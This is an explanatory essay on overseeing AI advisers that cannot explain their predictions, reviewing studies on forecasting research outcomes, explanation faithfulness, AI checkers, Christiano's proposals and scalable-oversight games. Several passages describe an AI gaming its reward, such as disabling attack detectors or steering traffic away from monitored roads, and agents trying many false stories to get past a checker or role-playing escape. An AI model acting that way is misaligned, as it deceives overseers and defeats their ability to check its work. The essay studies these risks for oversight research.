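In scientific research, the clearest evidence of unexplained skill comes from models trained on outcomes. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had a system read descriptions of two AI research ideas, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules, and predict which had performed better in tests. GPT-4.1 was right 51.4% of the time. After training on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool for finding related papers, it got 77% of 1,585 newer pairs right.

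The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on reasoning it had written itself, keeping only reasoning that had led to a correct prediction. Its accuracy was then about 48%. The model had learned to predict when trained on results alone, but training on its own explanations didn't teach it to do so. A good explanation may still exist. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model's reasoning was poor because it had been guessing when it wrote it.

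On 45 pairs about language models, the system was right on 29 (64.4%), while the majority view of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%). Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact raises the human score to 27, so the system's lead over people is less certain than its improvement from training.

The researchers call their system a black box, and they scored only its predictions. In place of explanations, they tested whether it relied on superficial features. When they added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, its accuracy held up. An AI then proposed hundreds of other features. The researchers tested 289 of them, and for 255 the system still did reasonably well when the feature pointed to the wrong idea. An overseer could run similar tests on an adviser that can't explain itself, and these can rule out bad reasons that somebody has thought of without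 revealing the adviser's actual reason.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, went further and looked at the reasoning. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in several ways and tested each version on their own pairs and on those of Wen and colleagues:

| Training | What the written reasoning was like | Accuracy on their own pairs | Accuracy on the other pairs |
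| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes only | None requested | 77.1% | 63.4% |
| Rewards for correct predictions, with no examples of reasoning | Missing or repetitive | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Examples of reasoning, then rewards (first method) | Coherent | 71.4% | 61.8% |
| Examples of reasoning, then rewards (second method) | Short and often superficial | 71.4% | 67.5% |

The version with coherent reasoning did no better than the version with superficial reasoning on the first set of pairs and did worse on the second. The superficial reasoning sometimes included the claim that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions gave no dates. That version's accuracy must have come from something missing from its written reasoning. The coherent reasoning may be no closer to the real basis of the predictions. Mule and colleagues inspected it but didn't test whether it was true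 or whether it would help a person spot a wrong prediction.

General-purpose models without this training have done much worse at predicting experiments in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer ones have since overtaken, on 405 questions from recent physics, chemistry and biology papers. The models got 14% to 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. The experts were better at judging which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they thought nobody could predict without the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they thought most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however confident they were. Some questions asked for an answer in the model's own words, which was graded using experts' rubrics on how well it described the result.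 This grading did not test whether the model's reasons would help somebody check its answer.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues reported a similar weakness in biology in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026). They showed models a series of experimental results and asked how likely a hypothesis was to be true. Leading models' probabilities were about as accurate as always giving the average rate at which such hypotheses hold. A model they trained to give better probabilities was 2.5 times as efficient as the best general model at choosing which experiments to run. These scores, too, don't measure whether the models' reasons for their predictions were right.

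### Testing the explanation itself

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test of whether an explanation reflects what the model is doing. An observer sees the model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly different question. A faithful explanation should make those predictions more accurate. If the adviser says that its forecast depends on the bus company's weak finances, the council should expect a different forecast for an otherwise identical city with a rich bus company. It can check by asking the adviser for that city's forecast.

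The paper finds that models' explanations help observers predict their behaviour, which is evidence that the explanations are not pure invention. They can still leave out most of what matters. If the adviser named four of the 300 clues, the council could better predict how the forecast changes when one of those four changes, but it would learn almost nothing about the other 296. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applies faithfulness tests to forecasting. It also trains simple classifiers on a forecasting model's internal activity, which may carry information missing from its written reasoning.

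It matters whether the adviser's explanation is faithful to the process that produced its forecast. If the adviser has been right about 200 cities, that record supports the process, but not an explanation written afterwards to please the council, even if the forecast attached to it is excellent. The council might approve the fare cut, see it succeed, conclude that the explanation was right, and then apply it to a tram line where it fails.

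### Refusing or trusting

When an AI has a good record but can't usably explain its predictions, its overseer must either approve something nobody can follow or refuse and lose the benefit, as in Christiano's particle-accelerator example. Refusing is a greater disadvantage when others don't refuse. In the same interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano argued that developers can't take AI slowly because their competitors aren't. A council competing with its neighbours for employers would feel a mild version of that pressure.

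Refusal is also hard to define. In an online discussion, Christiano pointed out that every action has many consequences people understand and many they don't. A council that approved only proposals it fully understood would have to reject even its own.

A commenter in that discussion asked why the overseer couldn't simply observe that a kind of action works and approve it for that reason. Christiano replied that this returns to the original problem, because the agent may know why the action only appeared to work. For example, an AI rewarded whenever its owner sees no sign of a cyberattack can earn the reward by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would have detected them. Similarly, if the council measures traffic with sensors on the main roads, an adviser could earn an excellent record by sending cars down side streets, and a better record would give the council less reason to check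 those streets.

The commenter then suggested that the overseer ask how much it would approve of the action if it had come up with the idea itself. Christiano replied that people who work out a sophisticated plan usually know why it should work. A powerful search can find a plan that merely scores well, and he thought such a search was dangerous no matter who ran it. The commenter objected that people take this risk too. Someone protecting a network might try different defences until one silences the alarm without stopping the attacks, then keep using it because the alarm no longer goes off.

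That objection seems right, and Christiano had conceded much of it. He accepted that reasoning from "similar things have worked before" is too useful to give up, and that it brings these risks even when the overseer rates actions in advance. The danger then depends largely on how hard something is searching for actions that look good. The system of Wen and colleagues gains nothing from favouring one idea over another, so its record is fairly good evidence about ordinary new ideas. It was right about 21 of 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, some of them written by an AI. But the researchers also propose using its scores to train an AI that generates ideas. That AI would be rewarded for finding ideas that the system overrates, so the system's accuracy on ideas that weren't designed to score well would be a poor guide to how often it overrated the new AI's ideas.

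### Paying for explanations that teach something new

Saunders proposes to remove the conflict between giving a good explanation and getting a high rating by letting the overseer learn from one action to the next. The overseer rates each action before reading its explanation, but uses everything it has learned from earlier explanations. The agent gets a separate reward for an explanation only if the explanation contains something the overseer couldn't already have worked out.

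Suppose the adviser finds a fare cut that looks good but will bankrupt the bus company. The council rates it 8 out of 10 on sight, and the adviser gets that 8 whether or not it explains the problem. If it does explain, it earns, say, another 3 for telling the council something new. The next time the adviser proposes such a scheme, the council recognises the problem and rates the scheme 2, and the adviser earns nothing for repeating the explanation. Training treats each proposal as a separate episode, so the adviser gains nothing by withholding the explanation to protect later ratings. The council can read the explanation after giving its rating and before acting, so it needn't carry out even the first bad scheme.

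This depends on explanations that generalise. If the adviser explains only what is wrong with one particular timetable, it can propose a slightly different one next week and collect the 8 again. Saunders lists three caveats:

- Each kind of explanation earns its reward only once, which makes explaining much harder to train.
- The agent may learn to carry out a deception before it learns to explain it, and during that time nobody can detect the problem.
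- Some deceptive actions may have no explanation that generalises.

The proposal removes a reason to withhold an explanation, but it doesn't enable the agent to put 300 clues into words. The overseer also needs some way to distinguish new information from an invented story, since the weather theory about Bob would be new to the trainer too.

### Putting what the data teaches into words

Later in 2020 Christiano proposed "learning the prior", which tries to keep the knowledge out of the model's unreadable numbers from the start. Instead of training a model directly on the cities' records, developers would search for a document that people could use to make the forecasts themselves:

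1. A candidate document, Z, sets out general beliefs about how cities work.
2. People judge how plausible Z is before they see the records.
3. People who assume that Z is true say how likely each past outcome was.
4. The search looks for the Z with the highest value of log P(Z) + Σ log P(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>, Z), where x<sub>i</sub> describes a city, y<sub>i</sub> is what happened there, and people supply both kinds of probability.
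5. People use the winning document to predict new cases, and a model learns to imitate their predictions so that they don't have to make every one.

Human judgement of plausibility keeps out rules that fit the past by accident. Suppose one document contains the rule that fare cuts fail where the bus company has no guaranteed subsidy, and another contains the rule that they fail in cities whose names begin with a vowel. If the vowel rule makes the past results four times as likely as the subsidy rule does, but people find it a thousand times less plausible, the subsidy rule still scores 250 times higher. The council could then read the subsidy rule, which it needed to foresee the service cuts.

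A document containing everything worth learning from hundreds of cities would be far too long to read. Christiano proposed having another model stand in for the document and answer questions about its contents, with amplification or debate helping people judge the answers. The method then has the weaknesses of debate, including obfuscated arguments. A strong search might also find a document that scores well because it misleads its readers.

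Barnes, who ran the physics debates with Christiano, wrote about the idea in 2021, calling it "imitative generalisation". At the end of that year, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu considered a version of it in a report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. They didn't think it would work in the worst case, in which the best way to predict the world doesn't use human concepts. People might then get good forecasts by following the document's rules, but be unable to tell what those rules implied for anything they cared about.

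*Introduction to inaccessible information* gives an example of such a mismatch. A model has information that an exotic kind of nanobot is making Alice cough, but the people asking have no concept of nanobots, so the closest answer it can give is "Alice is sick". Christiano has argued that losing this kind of detail may be tolerable as long as people can still check the effects on things they understand, such as whether Alice recovers. Likewise, the council could manage without understanding the adviser's 300 clues, but only if any harm appeared in something it was monitoring, and early enough to reverse the decision.

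## When other AI systems check the explanation

The council could use a second AI, rather than its own staff, to check the adviser's forecasts. The second AI could read the explanation about bus fares, test its causal links and look for omitted paths. It might get through the staff's list of 200 possible effects in an afternoon instead of 200 hours. If its verdicts were reliable, checking would again take little time, even for explanations that people find too long or too technical.

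The council would still have to decide what to do with each verdict. If the checker writes that the bus company's contract allows service cuts, someone can look that up in ten minutes. If the checker only rates the proposal 3 out of 10, the council has to trust the rating or look for the reason on its own.

### Recognising a flaw and stating it

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared three scores for a model on the same task:

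- G, for generator, is the average quality of a single answer.
- D, for discriminator, is the quality of the answer that the model's own ratings pick out of several attempts.
- C, for critique, is the quality of the answer picked out by written criticism. The model criticises each attempt, a person checks that the criticisms are valid, and the attempt with the least serious flaw wins.

If D is higher than G, the model can recognise better answers than it usually writes. If D is higher than C, its ratings reflect flaws that its critiques don't mention. Suppose a model writes a sound forecast 50% of the time (G), selects one 70% of the time when it chooses by its own ratings (D), and selects one 60% of the time when it chooses by critiques (C). The ten-point gap between D and C comes from flaws that lower the ratings but are missing from the critiques the council reads.

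The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't put into critiques. But the comparison was uneven, because a person helped produce C by removing invalid criticisms, while D relied on the model alone. On simple tasks, such as adding numbers or sorting words alphabetically, critiques did better than ratings.

Those models are now more than four years old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. The distinction still matters to an overseer, because the council can use a low rating without a reason to decide where to spend its own review time, but not to replace that review.

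### True reasons and useless advice

Much also depends on what the overseer asks the checker. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied AI explanations of refused requests, such as applications for public housing, food assistance and student aid. In one case, a family applying for US public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and owned a home it could live in. Either fact alone rules out admission. An AI correctly explained that the family's assets were too high, but if the family brought them under the limit and reapplied, the housing authority would refuse it again because of the home.

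Arunkumar V counts an explanation as giving recourse if some change to the facts it names would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. When a refusal has several independent grounds, the explanation has to name at least one fact from each. Once it's clear which facts an explanation names, a computer can determine whether it gives recourse by applying the rules to every possible change.

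Twenty models wrote explanations, and three AI judges each rated 2,800 of them from 1 to 5 on three questions. The study scores the ratings by AUROC, which is the chance that a judge rated a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1.

| Judge | Are the reasons true? | Would acting on it work? | Overall quality |
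| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

When asked about the reasons, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5, including many that wouldn't have helped the applicant. Better judges wouldn't have fixed this, because even an exact computer check of whether each explanation named a real ground for refusal had an AUROC of 0.49, about chance. Whether an explanation was true didn't predict whether it was useful. Similarly, all four links in the fare story are true, but commutes still get longer.

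The high scores for overall quality are partly due to question order, because the judges rated quality just after thinking about the outcome. When GPT-6 Luna answered one question at a time, its score on quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89 on the same 700 explanations, while its score on the outcome stayed at about 0.97.

An overseer should therefore ask an AI checker about the stated consequence as well as the causal story. If asked only whether the four links are true, the checker may approve the fare cut without considering the service cuts. Asking whether average commutes will fall by four minutes at least makes the service cuts relevant. But Qwen3.8-27B did poorly even when asked about the consequence, and the study could distinguish it from the stronger judges only because the exact answers were available.

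### What known rules do for a checker

Benefit rules are written down, and an application contains every fact they depend on. A judge can change the facts that the explanation names, apply the rules again and see whether the answer is still no. Because prediction is easy in this setting, the strong judges could succeed by making their own prediction and comparing it with the explanation. The council, by contrast, wanted an explanation because next year's commutes are hard to predict. When it asks the checker whether commutes will fall, it is asking the checker to make the prediction that the council would otherwise have made unaided, and the adviser's explanation may not make that task much easier for an AI than for a person.

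In the same study, Gemma-4-31B also wrote explanations. For refusals with several grounds, it gave recourse in 97% of cases when it could read the policy and 58% when it couldn't. For public housing, the figure fell from 100% to 15%. This suggests that access to the rules matters a lot, and there is no equivalent policy document for predicting how a city will respond to cheaper buses.

The task was harder when a refusal had more causes, even with the rules in view. The leading commercial models gave recourse in 92% to 99% of refusals with several grounds, but averaged 84% when there were four or more independent grounds. Telling the weaker models to list every rule that caused the refusal raised their success rate by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking what the applicant should change did not help. The council could similarly ask the adviser for every path it can identify from fares to commutes,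 but without a rule book it couldn't confirm that the list was complete.

AI judges also do well when they have a correct explanation to compare with. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025) gave models a series of numbers and a written note, and had them explain how the note should affect the forecast before making it. In one task, the record contained zeros from maintenance periods, which the forecast should have ignored. The researchers wrote a correct explanation for each of 71 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed them. When AI judges compared the models' explanations with these, they agreed with human judges about 92% to 93% of the time.

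Models, especially smaller ones, often explained correctly what the note implied without their forecasts improving by the 50% that the researchers required. Some of the strongest models tested did the same. A checker that correctly judges an explanation to be sound could therefore still be wrong to trust the forecast that comes with it.

### Proposals that nobody has tried

AI judges have done much worse without rules or an answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. An AI wrote the proposals in answer to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests don't cover. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident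 and gave scores at least two points apart.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated human performance at 77% by comparing each label with scores from other researchers, though different researchers had often scored the two proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, so humans may lead by somewhat more than 17 percentage points.

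Someone guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 attempts out of 20, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability evidently doesn't guarantee this kind of judgement.

Some of the errors look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, although they were instructed not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on pairs where both proposals answered the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs. On the other 74, Fable 5 reached 69%. Its accuracy also rose with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest effort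 to 60% at its highest.

A reader of the online post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the model used few words of reasoning and couldn't search the web. The objection seems reasonable, because a council that cared about the answer would give its checker much longer.

A deeper limitation is that the labels record only researchers' preferences. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a model that disagreed with a label may have been right. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, agreement among the researchers was only 53%. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether AI agents anticipate what researchers will go on to study, similarly warns that matching a community's choices doesn't by itself show quality. In that study, though, experts who didn't know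 the source judged the AI's unmatched proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers. This suggests the disagreement probably wasn't only a difference in taste, although the experts' judgments are also opinions rather than observed outcomes.

Models look far better when they can see results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), an AI chose a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, while a second AI ran each one and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, though the margin of error is 1.15 to 4.37. The tasks differ too much from those in TASTE for a clean comparison. Still, choosing the next experiment after seeing the last one is much more forgiving than rating a proposal in advance, because an AI checker rating in advance has no results it can use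 to correct its mistakes.

### Whether the checker can keep up

Christiano argues that a good checker can stay good as agents improve. If the adviser becomes able to plan years ahead instead of weeks, developers can give the checker whatever made that possible, perhaps more data or a better way of reasoning. They can even train one model both to propose actions and to answer questions about what those actions would do. Anyone who expects oversight to fail should then be able to name something that helps the agent but not the checker.

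One candidate is the earlier difficulty about knowledge that a model can't report, which Christiano has made a focus of his research. Even when the adviser and the checker share a network, the adviser may choose actions using a pattern that the checker doesn't use to answer questions. A separate, weaker checker may have no concept of that pattern.

Developers can also train the two systems on different signals, rewarding the adviser for plans that produce good results within the training run and the checker for answers that people, with help, judge to be accurate. If people misjudge side effects, the checker learns to misjudge them too. Systems trained on the same data will also miss the same things. If no bus company in the records ever ran short of money, neither system will predict the service cuts.

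An agent that can search through many explanations makes the checker's job harder, just as repeated false proposals did for the council. If an agent tries 100 false stories on a checker that wrongly passes 2% of them, at least one gets through about 87% of the time. If a more capable agent can try 1,000, halving the checker's error rate to 1% still leaves the agent almost certain to succeed. The error rate would have to fall to 0.2% to keep the chance at 87%, and to about 0.01% to bring it down to 10%. To keep the agent's chance of success from rising, the checker's error rate has to fall at least as fast as the number of attempts grows.

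This calculation applies to an agent that is looking for false stories, or that training has pushed towards them. An honest agent wouldn't exploit the checker's errors on purpose. Developers can also retrain the checker on the false stories it wrongly accepted, but only after somebody finds out that they were false. Retraining is therefore a serious remedy for forecasts about next week but a very slow one for forecasts about 2036.

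### Measuring oversight across a gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an adversary. They gave each model one Elo rating as overseer and another as adversary. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games in eleven. They then compared both ratings with the model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers.

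| Game | The overseer's job | As general ability rises | Estimated success against an adversary 400 points stronger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | Both sides improve, adversaries faster | 10.0% |
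| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a role-played story | Overseers improve, adversaries barely do | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks the best partly because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

The trends support Christiano's view more than the success rates do. In three of the four games, overseers gained more from general ability than adversaries did, so an overseer that kept pace with its adversary would do better over time. The low success rates apply to an overseer that is 400 points behind, and they generally fall further as the gap widens. Backdoor Code was the exception, but even there stronger models were only more likely to produce a working flaw, not better at hiding one.

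These success rates are calculated from fitted trends and already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose skill in some game rises point for point with general ability, and the game favours overseers enough that an overseer is evenly matched with an adversary 400 points stronger. Overseeing the stronger model directly then works 50% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them gives the overseer a 200-point advantage at each step, so each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. But if the game favours neither side, direct oversight works 9% of the time and the two-step chain 6%, because each extra step is another chance to fail.

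The calculation treats the steps as independent, but they may not be if all the overseers share a blind spot. The games also differ greatly from real oversight. The researchers told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, the planted flaws were often obvious to people, and another AI decided whether the role-played escape had succeeded. The debates assumed that the two debaters really opposed each other. Overseers did not have to predict what a policy would do in any of the games.

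Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, offer a firmer guarantee that several weak overseers together can keep a stronger agent's rate of harmful actions near a chosen limit. The overseers become more cautious after each harm and less cautious after each safe action. The method can't adjust until it observes whether an action did harm, so a council that won't see the effects of a tram line for ten years would have to wait that long to adjust.
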